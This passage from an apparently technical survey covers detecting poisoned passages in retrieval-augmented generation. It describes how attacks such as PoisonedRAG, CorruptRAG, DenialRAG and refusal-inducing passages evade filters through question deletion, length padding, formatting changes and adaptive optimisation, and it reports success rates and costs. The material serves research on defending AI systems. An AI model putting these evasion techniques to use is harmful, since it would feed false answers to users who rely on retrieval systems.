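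The 93% retrieval rate would also be lower in a full-sized test. This version of NQ had only 24,295 documents, and a passage needed only to reach the top ten. On the full corpus, as described earlier, passages containing the claim alone filled only about half of the top five results. The deletion shows that RAGuard depended on the question, but not that an attacker can leave the question out without making the passage less likely to be retrieved.

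### Matching the length

Removing the length shortcut is harder, because the text added to lengthen a passage has effects of its own. On the medical corpus, Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages to word counts typical of clean ones. They used three kinds of filler: sentences from clean documents, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and invented words. The shuffled filler serves as a control because it has the length and vocabulary of the real sentences without their meaning. If a detection filter fails with both the real and the shuffled sentences, the fluent content of the filler can't be the reason.

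| Filter | No padding | Clean sentences | Shuffled words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG clustering stage | 0.0% / 1.4% | 78.1% / 1.7% | 82.7% / 1.3% | 84.3% / 1.9% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% / 5.5% | 40.5% / 59.9% | 15.1% / 36.4% | 0.5% / 6.9% |
| DRS | 70.0% / 3.5% | 98.8% / 3.5% | 99.0% / 3.8% | 60.5% / 3.4% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's trained scorer | 0.0% / 0.0% | 98.3% / 0.0% | 98.6% / 0.0% | 96.8% / 0.0% |
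| Search for the question | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.1% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.5% |

The retriever still returned most of the padded passages: 84% with clean sentences, 96% with shuffled words and 97% with invented words.

The placebo also changed the conclusion for the GPT-2 perplexity filter and RAGuard. Both failed only when the filler was fluent, so the added length wasn't the cause. Kumar and Sahaym had opened an earlier draft with the perplexity result but withdrew that result after this test.

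TrustRAG's clustering stage failed with all three fillers. The clustering measures how alike passages are, and padding makes the five poisoned passages less alike as well as longer, so the failure doesn't show that TrustRAG counts words. With clean sentences as filler, RAGDefender removed 59.5% of the poisoned passages and 59.9% of the clean ones, which is no better than removing passages at random.

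In the last row of the table, every padded passage still contained the target question, and a plain string search caught nearly all of them. The trained scorer missed almost all of them, even though it received the same information as one of its inputs. It had learned from its training data to associate short passages with poison, so it treated long passages as probably clean. In a smaller run with shuffled filler, removing document length from the scorer's inputs lowered the miss rate from 98.8% to 2.6%. A set of decision trees trained on the same inputs, including length, missed none.

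How much each shortcut matters depends on the corpus. Deleting the question raised the scorer's miss rate by 0.9 percentage points on the medical corpus and by 42.1 on the financial one. Padding raised it by 98.3 points on the medical corpus but only 1.4 on the financial one. Someone who tested only the deletion on medical text would conclude that the scorer relies on the passages' content. *TriShieldRAG* and the article on TrustRAG each removed one shortcut and came to opposite conclusions.

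### A wrong threshold or a lost signal

A change to the poison can raise a detector's miss rate in two ways. Poisoned passages may still score higher than clean ones but no longer reach the threshold, in which case lowering the threshold recovers some or all of the detection. Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse. In what they call signal collapse, the scores of poisoned and clean passages overlap so much that every threshold either lets through a lot of poison or removes a lot of clean text.

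Reporting the miss rate twice, at the deployed threshold and at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean passages, usually tells them apart. These are the results for their trained scorer on medical text:

| Change to the poison | Miss rate, deployed threshold | Miss rate, 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| Invented-word padding | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.999 |
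| Shuffled-word padding | 98.6% | 32.1% | 0.953 |
| Clean-sentence padding | 98.3% | 57.0% | 0.880 |
| Padding, and question deleted | 100% | 95.7% | 0.483 |

With invented words, the scorer still ranked the passages almost perfectly, so a new threshold would catch all the poison. With shuffled words, a new threshold would catch about two-thirds of it. With both shortcuts removed, the ranking was no better than chance, though this result comes from a smaller run. In that case, setting the threshold from clean scores, which the previous section described as a partial repair, lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 points.

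A reader needs the deployed miss rate to see the problem in the second and third rows, and AUROC to distinguish those rows from the last one.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two changes together also made the poison hard for the retriever to find. Only 18% of those passages were still among the ten candidates, so the attack mostly failed without any detector. Kumar and Sahaym's test on NQ is more convincing. They took real passages, changed only the fact in question and adjusted the length. The retriever returned 86% of the altered passages, the scorer missed 95% of them, and its AUROC was 0.518.

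Resetting the threshold would not fix RAGuard's failure on the NQ passages without the question either. At a 5% false positive rate, it still missed 79.6% of them.

A signal can also disappear without anyone editing the passages. Dahal and Xiong tested six detectors on attacks against Llama-3-8B. Two of them measure how much the scores within one retrieved set differ, one by a gap and the other by overall dispersion. With one poisoned passage, both had an AUROC of 0.999, and on HotpotQA the gap detector intercepted all 60 answers that contained the target answer, at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. With five poisoned passages, the AUROC of both fell to 0.46, and none of the six detectors intercepted more than 4 of 96 such answers, even at a nominal rate of 20%. This is probably because five poisoned passages left few or no clean ones for them to contrast with.

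Another of the six, which uses the minimum score, had an AUROC of 0.000 with five poisoned passages, meaning that it ranked every poisoned set as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing the rule would have given a perfect result, but Dahal and Xiong declined because doing so after seeing the attack would have fitted the detector to it.

### How far these experiments reach

The study by Kumar and Sahaym is small. They split 100 target questions per corpus into three parts and used 40 for each evaluation, with five PoisonedRAG passages per question. Passages for the same question tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch or miss all five together. In that case, a perfect result on 40 questions is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The corpora had 21,000 to 34,000 documents, far fewer than the millions in most tests of these attacks. The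 study also used only one small retriever and no reranker.

All seven published defences were tested as re-implementations, although the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender gave similar results. Using a re-implementation matters more for RAGuard, because it missed about five times as much poison on NQ as Cheng and colleagues reported from tests that concentrated on white-box attacks. The fall after the deletion is large enough that the original RAGuard would probably show one too, but its size could differ.

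The researchers also regenerated the poisoned passages from published templates in 15 of the 16 combinations of four attacks and four corpora. The exception was PoisonedRAG on NQ. The deletion experiment is the strongest part of the study because it used that combination, whereas the padding experiment on medical text used regenerated passages.

The pair of checks is poor at predicting results for individual detectors. Kumar and Sahaym compared the predicted direction with the outcome for 90 combinations of corpus, attack and defence, and the prediction was wrong in 40. They claim only that the pair identifies corpora on which detectors get near-perfect scores too easily, and their evidence for that comes from four corpora. The checks are best used as a warning that a test may be too easy. Only a control experiment can show whether a particular detector relied on the shortcut.

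### A checklist for detection claims

Kumar and Sahaym propose six rules for reporting a detection result. The list below contains these rules as questions for a reader, along with further questions about the number of poisoned passages, the sample size and the code.

1. What exactly did the researchers insert? Reconstruct the full passage, including anything the attack's code adds, and compute its containment and length overlap. Look also for repeated sentences.
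2. Would a string search or a word count do as well on the same test? If so, the result is no evidence that the detector does anything more.
3. Did they remove each shortcut in turn? One control isn't enough, and a control that adds text needs a placebo filler. Changes that made no difference are worth reporting, because they suggest that the detector relies on something else.
4. What were the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the threshold they would actually use? A miss rate of zero means little if the filter removes more than half of the clean passages.
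5. How does the detector compare with others at the same false-positive rate? Comparing each at its own threshold can reward the one that removes the most.
6. If the detector gives probabilities, were they accurate at the share of poison found in use? Check also whether the scores bunch at a few values, since moving the threshold between them then changes nothing.
7. How many poisoned passages did each question have? A result for five may not hold for one, or the reverse.
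8. How many target questions were there? Many tests use 100, and no misses on 100 independent questions still allows a true miss rate of 3%.
9. If a modified attack passed the detector, did the retriever still return the passage, and did it still make the false claim?
10. Did the test use the developers' code or a re-implementation?

Jiao and colleagues report that GuardRAG, described earlier, removed all the black-box PoisonedRAG passages on both HotpotQA and NQ. They also give a false-positive rate, which makes the result more informative than most in the survey. But the poisoned passages in this attack both copy the question and resemble one another. GuardRAG relies on the group of similar passages, so deleting the question might change little. Padding the passages, or planting only one, would be a harder test.

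## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Most test results so far come from passages written before the detector existed, or by someone who wasn't trying to evade it. They show that a detector catches those passages, but not how it would do against an attacker who has read about it. If a detector looks for a feature that 98% of a benchmark's poisoned passages have, it misses 2% of them, whether removing the feature would take an attacker ten seconds or would ruin the attack. The readability filter described earlier did well against poison from BEAST and badly against Adversarial Decoding, which optimises for readability. Adding more old attacks to the benchmark doesn't solve this, because their developers weren't trying to evade this detector either.

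Researchers who study image classifiers encountered the problem of attackers who know the detector earlier. An adversarial example is an input, often a picture, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks against ten published methods for detecting such inputs and defeated all ten. *TriShieldRAG* recounts that later studies defeated seven of nine defences from a single conference, and then thirteen more. This work led to the practice of attacking each defence with full knowledge of how it works, and changing strategy if the first attempt fails.

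### What a fair test specifies

"Adaptive" can describe attackers with very different abilities, so a success rate means little unless the researchers state the following:

- what the attacker knows about the detector, including its threshold;
- which models the attacker can run or inspect, and which clean passages the attacker can read;
- how many times the attacker can query the system, and whether each reply reveals a score or only a yes or no;
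- how many passages the attacker can insert, and how much computing time each one gets;
- what counts as success.

Kumar and Sahaym assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the thresholds. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The attacker's access to clean passages matters most for filters that compare passages with one another. Anyone can look up the web pages that a public search service is likely to retrieve, but an outsider usually can't read a company's internal documents.

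Kumar and Sahaym count an evasion as successful only if the retriever still returns the edited passage, the passage still makes its false claim, and the filter lets it through. A miss rate measures only the third condition. The table below gives the full results for their trained scorer in the test described earlier for NQ, which used passages with a single altered fact and adjusted length. The last column is the product of the other two.

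| Corpus | Still retrieved | Missed by the scorer, of those retrieved | Retrieved and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 86% | 95% | 82% |
| Medical | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Legal | 76% | 50% | 38% |

A passage can meet these conditions, keeping its false claim and reaching the generator, without changing the answer. A complete test would therefore also measure attack success rate on the same passages.

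### Optimising against the Attention-Variance Filter

Choudhary and colleagues tested their own filter against an attacker with nearly complete access. The attacker can run and inspect the generator, knows the filter, and has the question and the exact clean passages that will surround the poisoned one. An optimiser then edits a PoisonedRAG passage to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

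The first term, $\mathcal{L}_1$, is low when the generator is likely to give the target answer. The second, $\mathcal{L}_2$, is the variance of the passages' attention scores, which the filter uses to decide whether to remove anything. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The two terms conflict because the words that produce the target answer also attract attention. Removing those words lowers the variance but weakens the attack, as expected from the earlier argument about stealth and effect.

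The researchers used two existing optimisers from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They tested 20 questions per dataset with one poisoned passage in ten. Each cell lists the attack success rates for the two optimisers in order.

| Generator | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | RealtimeQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15% / 35% | 30% / 20% | 10% / 10% |
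| Mistral-7B | 25% / 20% | 25% / 15% | 35% / 25% |

On average, the adaptive attack succeeded against the filter 22% of the time. Ordinary PoisonedRAG passages succeeded about 7% of the time against the same filter with the same two generators, but that figure covers all 100 questions per dataset. For the adaptive test, the researchers gave priority to questions on which existing attacks had already worked, which probably raised the success rates considerably. On NQ with Mistral-7B, the adaptive attack succeeded 35% of the time against the filter, while ordinary PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 9% of the full set with no defence. Choudhary and colleagues say that the adaptive rates remain below those of an undefended system, but the published figures can't establish this because the two groups of questions differ.

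Twenty questions is also a small sample. The 35% rate comes from seven successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 59%.

Attack success rate understates the damage here. Averaged over the table, the system gave the correct answer 35% of the time, the target answer 22% of the time, and neither 43% of the time. The system may have missed some of these questions even without an attack, but an attacker who only wanted to prevent correct answers would probably have succeeded more than 22% of the time.

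The researchers placed each passage directly in the retrieved set, without testing whether it would be retrieved. Editing a passage for its effect on the generator may lower its similarity to the question, so some of these passages might never have reached the top ten. The researchers also ran the attention filter alone, without a wording filter that might have caught awkward optimised text. But the attacker had only one passage per question and stopped after at most 100 steps, so the results aren't an upper limit on what such an attacker could do.

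### What the computing time protects

The optimisation took an average of 1.7 to 5.2 hours per question on a high-end graphics processor, depending on the model, dataset and optimiser. In the slowest setting, 20 questions took 4.3 days. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that the attack takes about a thousand times as long to run as PoisonedRAG, and regard it as an extreme case that would be impractical at scale.

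Whether this cost deters an attacker depends on how many answers they want to change. The attack took an average of 3.3 hours of computing per question across all settings and succeeded 22% of the time, so each changed answer took about 15 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that is $45 per changed answer. Changing the answers to 10,000 questions would cost $450,000, which might well deter an attacker. But a company that wants a shopping assistant to give a false answer about one competitor's product would hardly notice the expense.

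The computing time also depends on the optimisers used. Both are general-purpose methods that were built for jailbreaks and run the generator repeatedly to compare small edits. The filter's design does not guarantee that an attack must work this way. A faster optimiser would reduce the computing time, and a language model trained to write low-attention poison would spread the computation used in training over every later question. Changing the strategy may help an attacker more than searching harder. InceptionRAG, described earlier, usually defeated an attention-based defence by splitting the false claim's support between two passages, so hours of computing per question may not be a lasting barrier.

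The attacker's need for access to the system may protect it for longer than the computing time the attack requires. Each passage is optimised for one question, one generator and one set of clean passages, so it may lose its effect or exceed the filter's threshold if the operator replaces the generator or new documents displace the old ones. Choudhary and colleagues didn't measure how quickly this happens. These changes would probably protect a news service most, because its retrieved sets change daily, and would do least for an archive that rarely changes and runs on a public model.

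### An attacker who learns only what gets through

Kumar and Sahaym gave their attacker much less access. It can't inspect the detector and learns only whether each version of a passage passed. The attacker starts with a passage that omits the target question and is as long as a typical clean passage, then tries different wordings, with at most 500 queries per passage. It uses a separate small encoder to estimate whether the retriever would still return each version.

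On NQ, the researchers' own trained scorer missed 97.7% of the resulting passages, compared with only 3% of the ordinary PoisonedRAG passages without the question in the same experiment. Most of that increase may have come before the first query, because the scorer already missed 95% of the retrieved passages in the test with a single altered fact and adjusted length, which involved no queries. If so, limiting how often a user can query the system would have protected this detector very little.

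Feedback could help an attacker more against a detector that is harder to fool from the start. If the system cites its sources, the attacker can see which passages reached the generator. But the attacker has to get each new version into the corpus before testing it, so 500 queries might require 500 edits to the same page, which an operator could notice. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can avoid this problem by testing versions offline.

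Kumar and Sahaym then gave the finished passages to the other detectors in their study, which missed between 6.9% and 100% of them. The detector that missed 6.9% had also blocked almost every clean passage, so its low miss rate is not evidence of robustness. The passages were optimised against only one scorer. The miss rates are therefore lower bounds on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because an attacker targeting a different detector could submit the same passages or use the queries to find better ones. Catching most of these passages shows only that a detector doesn't share all of the scorer's weaknesses.

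Even the 97.7% figure is a lower bound in one respect, because Kumar and Sahaym tried only one automated method and didn't have a language model or a person rewrite the passages.

### Layers that share a blind spot

Operators often compensate for one detector's weakness by adding others. If three detectors each miss 10% of poisoned passages and their errors are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. If the second and third always miss the same passages, but the first's errors are still independent of theirs, the combined miss rate is 1%. If the attacker can also reliably evade the first, the rate rises to 10%.

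*TriShieldRAG* describes a three-layer defence and an attack on it by the same researchers. The first layer screens each document as it enters the corpus. The second reranks the retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, based on their source and their consistency with one another, and gives little weight to their similarity to the question. The third has three language models from different vendors answer the question and compares their answers. On the full NQ corpus, with the original PoisonedRAG passages and 100 target questions, the three layers reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

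All the adaptive attacker knew about the first layer was that its score depended mainly on whether a document contained an exact copy of the target question. The attacker changed only the documents' formatting and left the false claims intact. This lowered the score from 0.5 to 0 and got all 500 test documents past the screen, without optimisation, queries or access to the retriever.

| Dataset | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, all three layers |
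|---|---|---|
| NQ | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | 86% | 85% |

Once the attack bypassed the first layer, the other two provided no protection because both depend on the retrieved set as a whole. When most of that set is poisoned, the poisoned passages are consistent with one another and can rank as trustworthy, and all three language models receive the same false evidence. In one measurement, the models' agreement reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time. An operator who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have placed high trust in answers that were almost always wrong.

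The researchers had expected the last two layers to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages were poisoned. They measured limits of 21%, 25% and 56% on three corpora. On the corpus with the 21% limit, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when one passage in five was poisoned, which is close to the limit, and 42% of the time when two in five were.

Using models from different vendors doesn't make their errors independent if they all read the same passages. *TriShieldRAG* concludes that answering from each passage in isolation, as RobustRAG does, is a better basis for a vote.

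Without a defence, the original attack succeeded 79% of the time on NQ, but the version that passes the first layer succeeded only 56% of the time, probably because leaving out the question made the passages harder to retrieve. The defence therefore hindered the attacker a little, since the best attack in these tests succeeded 79% of the time without it and 62% with it. That 17-point reduction is a fairer estimate of the defence's value than the 78-point reduction in the test with old passages.

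### A detector with a secret part

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, try to keep a determined attacker from testing passages against the detector at all. Their filter measures how each retrieved passage changes the internal state of an encoder that the operator chooses separately from the generator. It works as follows:

1. It runs the encoder on the question alone, which gives a vector $h_0$, and on the question with each passage, which gives a vector $h_i$. The shift $\delta_i = h_i - h_0$ represents the passage's effect.
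2. It keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one passage, and shortens unusually long shifts.
3. It subtracts the average shift, because all the passages concern the same topic and would otherwise look alike.
4. It finds the geometric median of the results, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. A minority of outliers can't move this point far.
5. It removes the passages that differ most in direction from this point and from their nearest neighbours, and gives the generator at most half of the original set.

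With Contriever and one poisoned passage in ten, the filter lowered black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32–61% to 3–11% across three datasets and three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. On clean questions, it reduced accuracy by an average of 6 points, and by 15 points in the worst case (Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA).

Quan and colleagues also tested three attackers who knew the whole algorithm. Each generated PoisonedRAG passages and selected those most likely to get past a particular step. This raised the success rate only slightly, for example from 8% to 11% on HotpotQA. But these attackers had no access to the encoder, its vectors or the filter's decisions, so they had to choose passages using a rough substitute. They also selected from existing passages without optimising the wording, so their search was much weaker than the one against the Attention-Variance Filter.

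Quan and colleagues argue that editing the text can't erase the trace of a false claim, because the attacker doesn't control the encoder. But an attacker with a copy of the encoder could compute the same shifts as the filter, and this reason would no longer apply. They also prove that the filter removes all the poisoned passages under certain conditions, including that these passages are a minority and that their shifts differ enough from those of clean passages. An adaptive attacker would try to break the second condition, and the proof doesn't show how difficult that is.

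Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the choice of encoder could serve as a secret key, but a key has to be hard to guess. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, and so are the three alternatives the paper tests. An attacker could try to write one passage that passes the filter with all four. An operator could make the encoder harder to guess by training a private version or changing it from time to time. Even then, a system that cites its sources reveals some of the filter's decisions, as in Kumar and Sahaym's test. Quan and colleagues call direct query access to the encoder an open problem.

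### Raising the cost or limiting the damage

These results support two views of what detection is for. Choudhary and colleagues treat it as a way to make attacks harder. A filter can be useful without stopping every attacker, because many have little time or access, and a passage that a language model could once write from one prompt now takes hours of optimisation. Evasion can also weaken an attack, as the drop from 79% to 56% on undefended NQ shows. On this view, an operator should ask how much effort a successful attack takes with the detector in place.

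The opposing view is that attackers have the advantage because they can study a detector for as long as they need after an operator publishes or deploys it, then adapt to it. *TriShieldRAG* raises a more basic objection: a fluent poisoned passage may have no defect except that it is false, and no statistic computed from its surface measures falsity. If these objections hold, a safer design would limit what any passage can do, whether or not it has been identified as poisoned.

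As *TriShieldRAG* describes it, Cordon-MAS keeps retrieved passages away from the model that writes the answer. One language model reads the passages and turns them into structured records of the claims they make. A second model checks the claims against one another, and the model that writes the answer receives only the claims that passed. A hidden instruction or a persuasive paragraph therefore can't influence that model directly, however ordinary it looks to a detector. The system needs three or four model calls in sequence for each question, so the user waits longer.

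This design restricts the form an attack can take, but false claims can still get through. Suppose three poisoned passages credit John Williams with the theme from *Mission: Impossible* and one clean passage credits Lalo Schifrin. All four become tidy records, and a check that compares sources would tend to favor Williams. Requiring a second source for every claim would also block the memo with the travel allowance, since no other document contains the figure. The first two models still read untrusted text, so an attacker could try to mislead them. RobustRAG has similar limits, except on questions where it can give a guarantee.

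An operator can combine the two approaches, and the earlier results for the attention filter followed by RobustRAG suggest that the combination works well against old attacks. How much to spend on each depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A filter that adds $45 to what an attacker pays for each false answer may be enough to protect an encyclopedia search tool from bulk spam. In a system that approves payments, one false answer could be worth thousands of dollars, so the operator should assume that some poisoned passages will pass the filter and require confirmation from outside the corpus before acting on an answer.

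## Comparing attacks: which are caught and which pass

A filter can catch an attack only if it checks for something that kind of attack has to include in its passages. An attack on a particular retriever may need a string of improbable words, while one that only makes a false claim can be written entirely in ordinary prose.

### Thirteen attacks and two simple filters

The widest comparison is the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which tested 13 attacks against seven defences. Seven attacks are meant to produce a false answer, three a refusal, and three a refusal whenever the question contains a trigger. The benchmark used the set-up described earlier, with Contriever, cosine similarity and GPT-4o-mini. Two of the defences only filter passages, flagging those with high perplexity under Llama 2 or a large embedding norm.

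The table gives the results on NQ. Accuracy is the share of retrieved passages that a filter classified correctly. The last column compares attack success with no defence and with the perplexity filter.

| Attack | What the passage contains | Clean share of retrieved set | Norm filter accuracy | Perplexity filter accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Question, false claim | 4% | 4% | 4% | 62% → 60% |
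| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Optimised words, false claim | 4% | 4% | 4% | 64% → 63% |
| Instruction, black-box | Question, command to give the target answer | 9% | 9% | 9% | 94% → 94% |
| Instruction, white-box | Optimised words, the same command | 7% | 7% | 7% | 97% → 98% |
| AGGD | Optimised words, false claim | 22% | 22% | 46% | 51% → 50% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | Question, template with both answers | 14% | 14% | 22% | 89% → 90% |
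| CorruptRAG-AK | The same, rewritten as ordinary prose | 5% | 5% | 14% | 88% → 89% |
| JamInject | Question, command to refuse | 25% | 25% | 25% | 85% → 85% |
| JamOracle | Text that leads a model to decline | 17% | 17% | 17% | 87% → 88% |
| JamOpt | Text refined until the system declines | 24% | 24% | 24% | 59% → 63% |
| AgentPoison | Optimised trigger, command to refuse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% → 100% |
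| BadRAG | Optimised words, prompt that provokes a refusal | 63% | 63% | 63% | 35% → 35% |
| Phantom | Much the same as BadRAG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% → 4% |

A filter that flags nothing gets every clean passage right and every poisoned one wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of passages that are clean. The norm filter has exactly this accuracy for all 13 attacks, and the perplexity filter has it for ten. Both apparently flagged almost nothing on NQ, so their false-positive rates of 0% don't show that they can tell clean passages from poisoned ones. The perfect accuracy against Phantom only means that none of its passages reached the retrieved set.

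The published miss rates for BadRAG, AGGD and CorruptRAG are misleadingly low. Neither filter flagged anything in the BadRAG test, yet both have a published miss rate of 51%. About half of the questions seem to have had no poisoned passage, and the average counts each of those as a miss rate of zero. For AGGD and the two versions of CorruptRAG, the perplexity filter's published miss rate is 0%, which can't be right. The filter had no false positives, so the 54% of passages it got wrong in the AGGD test must all be poisoned passages that it missed. The accuracies imply that it caught at most about a third of AGGD's poisoned passages and a tenth of CorruptRAG's.

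The norm filter probably failed because the benchmark ranked passages by cosine similarity, which gives an attacker no reason to lengthen a vector.

### Optimised words

In principle, passages made of optimised tokens stand out most, as the section on wording explained. The benchmark's results on its other datasets support this better than its results on NQ do. On HotpotQA, the perplexity filter caught all of AgentPoison's passages with a false-positive rate of 7%, and all of BadRAG's with no false positives. On SQuAD, a set of questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, it also caught all of AgentPoison's passages, with a false-positive rate of 3%.

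Surprisingly, the same filter missed every AgentPoison passage on NQ. Zhang and colleagues don't publish their thresholds, but they say that it is hard to choose a reliable one for a corpus drawn from many sources. A few clean passages with very high perplexity can push the threshold so high that even optimised text stays below it, and the clean passages in NQ vary enormously in perplexity.

Detecting poisoned passages didn't always restore the model's answers. On SQuAD, the perplexity filter found AgentPoison's passages, but the model still refused to answer 64% of questions, down from 100% without the filter. The trigger may be part of the reason, since the researchers noticed that adding triggers to questions often led the model to reply "I don't know" even without an attack. An operator who measured only refusals would conclude that the filter had mostly failed.

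Rewording the user's question before retrieval takes little compute and can defend against attacks that rely on a trigger by removing it. It lowered AgentPoison's success rate from 99% to 48% on NQ and from 100% to 19% on SQuAD. It made no difference on NQ against black-box PoisonedRAG, which needs no trigger.

### Commands and refusals

An embedded instruction can be written in ordinary words, and the perplexity filter caught no passages from the black-box version of this attack on any of the benchmark's five original datasets.

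An obvious check is to search passages for commands, but none of the benchmark's seven defences does this, so the benchmark gives no miss rate for it. Such a check would wrongly flag documents that quote commands for legitimate reasons, such as a manual for the company's own chatbot or an article about prompt injection. The attention a passage receives is a better-tested signal, and the Attention-Variance Filter, which uses this signal, did well against instruction attacks.

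Passages that cause refusals are harder to detect. JamInject contains a command to refuse, so a search for commands might find it. JamOracle contains only text that leads a model to decline, and the perplexity filter caught none of its passages on NQ, HotpotQA or MS MARCO. JamOpt refines its text automatically, which seems to leave some odd wording. The filter caught none of its passages on NQ, but it caught about 30% on HotpotQA with 2% false positives and nearly 40% on MS MARCO with no false positives.

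Tracing doesn't help much either, since RAGForensics missed most of the poisoned passages from these attacks. The soft failures discussed in the section on wording are even harder to catch, because the answer doesn't look like a refusal.

Refusals are much easier to prevent than to detect, at least in the benchmark. Two of the defences tested there let the generator use information from its training. InstructRAG prompts it to explain how the passages support its answer and to ignore them if they don't help. AstuteRAG prompts it to write out that information first and then combine it with the passages.

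| Attack (NQ) | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JamInject | 85% | 7% | 8% | 53% |
| JamOracle | 87% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Instruction, black-box | 94% | 41% | 42% | 28% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 62% | 69% | 26% |

A model that learned the answer in training is unlikely to follow a passage that merely discourages it from answering, but it often adopts a different answer supplied by a passage. This defence depends on the question. GPT-4o-mini can answer many NQ questions without retrieval, but if a poisoned passage blocked a question about a company's travel allowance, the model would have no learned answer to give instead.

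TrustRAG did best in the benchmark, keeping attack success on NQ to at most 6% for all 13 attacks. The benchmark gave every attack several poisoned passages per question, which suits TrustRAG's clustering stage.

None of the Phantom attack's poison was retrieved, so the Phantom test shows how TrustRAG affects clean passages. TrustRAG removed 26% of them on NQ, 31% on HotpotQA and 50% on MS MARCO. On the version of NQ with five extra correct passages per question, it removed essentially every retrieved passage, probably because the extra passages resemble one another, as standard poisoned passages do. The system answered at least 98% of these questions correctly without an attack or a defence, but only about 72% with TrustRAG during the Phantom test.

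### Reusable parts and unknown questions

Writing a new passage for every question limits how many answers an attacker can change. *Eyes-on-Me* describes an attack that avoids this by dividing the poisoned document into two interchangeable parts. One part gets the document retrieved, and the other contains instructions for the generator. After optimising once, the attacker can swap in a new topic or instruction without optimising again. The attack reportedly succeeded 2.6 times as often as earlier attacks and misled commercial systems.

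The subtitle of *Eyes-on-Me* calls the attack's reusable parts "attention-steering attractors", so attention filters are the natural test. A passage that works by drawing the generator's attention should raise the score that the Attention-Variance Filter measures. It might still pass if several such passages share the attention, or if the extra attention falls on a few tokens and is diluted by averaging over the whole passage. The paper's plain-language summary mentions no test against an attention filter, and *SilentRetrieval* left the attack out of its comparison because the code wasn't available, so the attack's resistance to such filters is best treated as unknown.

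If the attacker inserts the same optimised text into passages about unrelated topics, the repetition may leave another trace, which a defender could look for at ingestion. Legitimate documents also share boilerplate, such as copyright notices and page footers, but it is easy to recognise and exclude.

Most attacks in the benchmark assume that the attacker knows the target question. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* argues that this is unrealistic, because the attacker would have to observe users' questions and insert passages in time to affect the answers. A system that updates its corpus only at intervals would defeat the attack. DirtyRAG instead uses a language model to write passages without knowing the question or having access to the retriever's parameters, and an attacker can prompt the model to deliver any message.

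*DirtyRAG* also reports that a trivial perplexity filter detects earlier attacks with an AUROC of 0.9 or more. This is plausible for optimised passages, but Kumar and Sahaym's test of black-box PoisonedRAG on NQ showed that it isn't true of all earlier attacks. *DirtyRAG* claims that its own passages withstand standard defences.

An attacker who doesn't know the question can't copy it into the passage, so searching for the question's exact words won't detect the attack. The passage must instead rank well for many possible questions about its topic. An operator who logs retrievals could count how many different questions retrieve each passage and review new passages with high counts. Good overview articles would also have high counts, so a high count alone is a poor reason to delete a passage.

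### A single fluent passage

CorruptRAG, DenialRAG and SilentRetrieval need only one poisoned passage per question, so a defender cannot detect them by looking for similarities between poisoned passages. Each attack must also counter the clean passages that give the correct answer.

CorruptRAG presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement. One version uses a fixed template containing both answers. In the other, a language model rewrites the templated text as ordinary reference prose. This rewritten version had the highest success rate of the benchmark's 13 attacks under both InstructRAG and AstuteRAG. A generator that learned the old answer in training can still accept the new one, because the passage explains why the two differ.

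Earlier attacks usually avoided the correct answer or mentioned it only indirectly, presumably because stating it could make the model more likely to give it. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) instead names the correct answer, rejects it outright and gives a reason. The attacker can insert one passage of at most 100 words and knows only the question, the correct answer and the intended wrong answer.

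Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four other single-passage attacks on three datasets and eight language models. DenialRAG had the highest success rate with Mistral-7B on all three datasets, but other attacks did better with some of the other models. When they removed parts of the DenialRAG passage in turn, they found that the denial mattered most. They also tested five defences (rewording the question, InstructRAG, TrustRAG, RobustRAG and AstuteRAG), and some attacks still succeeded against each one in at least some settings. Only TrustRAG filters passages, and its clustering stage looks for groups of passages, so this is a weak test of whether a single injected passage can be detected.

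The one sign of a denial is that the passage names two rival answers and rejects one that other retrieved passages support. A model that checks for contradictions should flag this conflict, but it would flag an honest correction for the same reason. For example, "Many people credit John Williams with this theme, but Lalo Schifrin wrote it" is true, and swapping the names produces a poisoned sentence with the same length, structure and vocabulary. Perplexity might differ slightly, because a language model that has learned the fact will assign the wrong name a lower probability, but the names account for only a few tokens of a 100-word passage.

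### SilentRetrieval and its detection rates

*SilentRetrieval* reports the most complete set of detection rates for a single fluent passage. The attack starts from a real passage that already ranks first for the question, edits some of its words to keep it easy to retrieve, and has a language model add a sentence in the same style that makes the false claim. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters. On a version of NQ with 361,000 passages, the poisoned passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, and the attack succeeded 57.5% of the time with Llama-2-7B, as judged by GPT-4.

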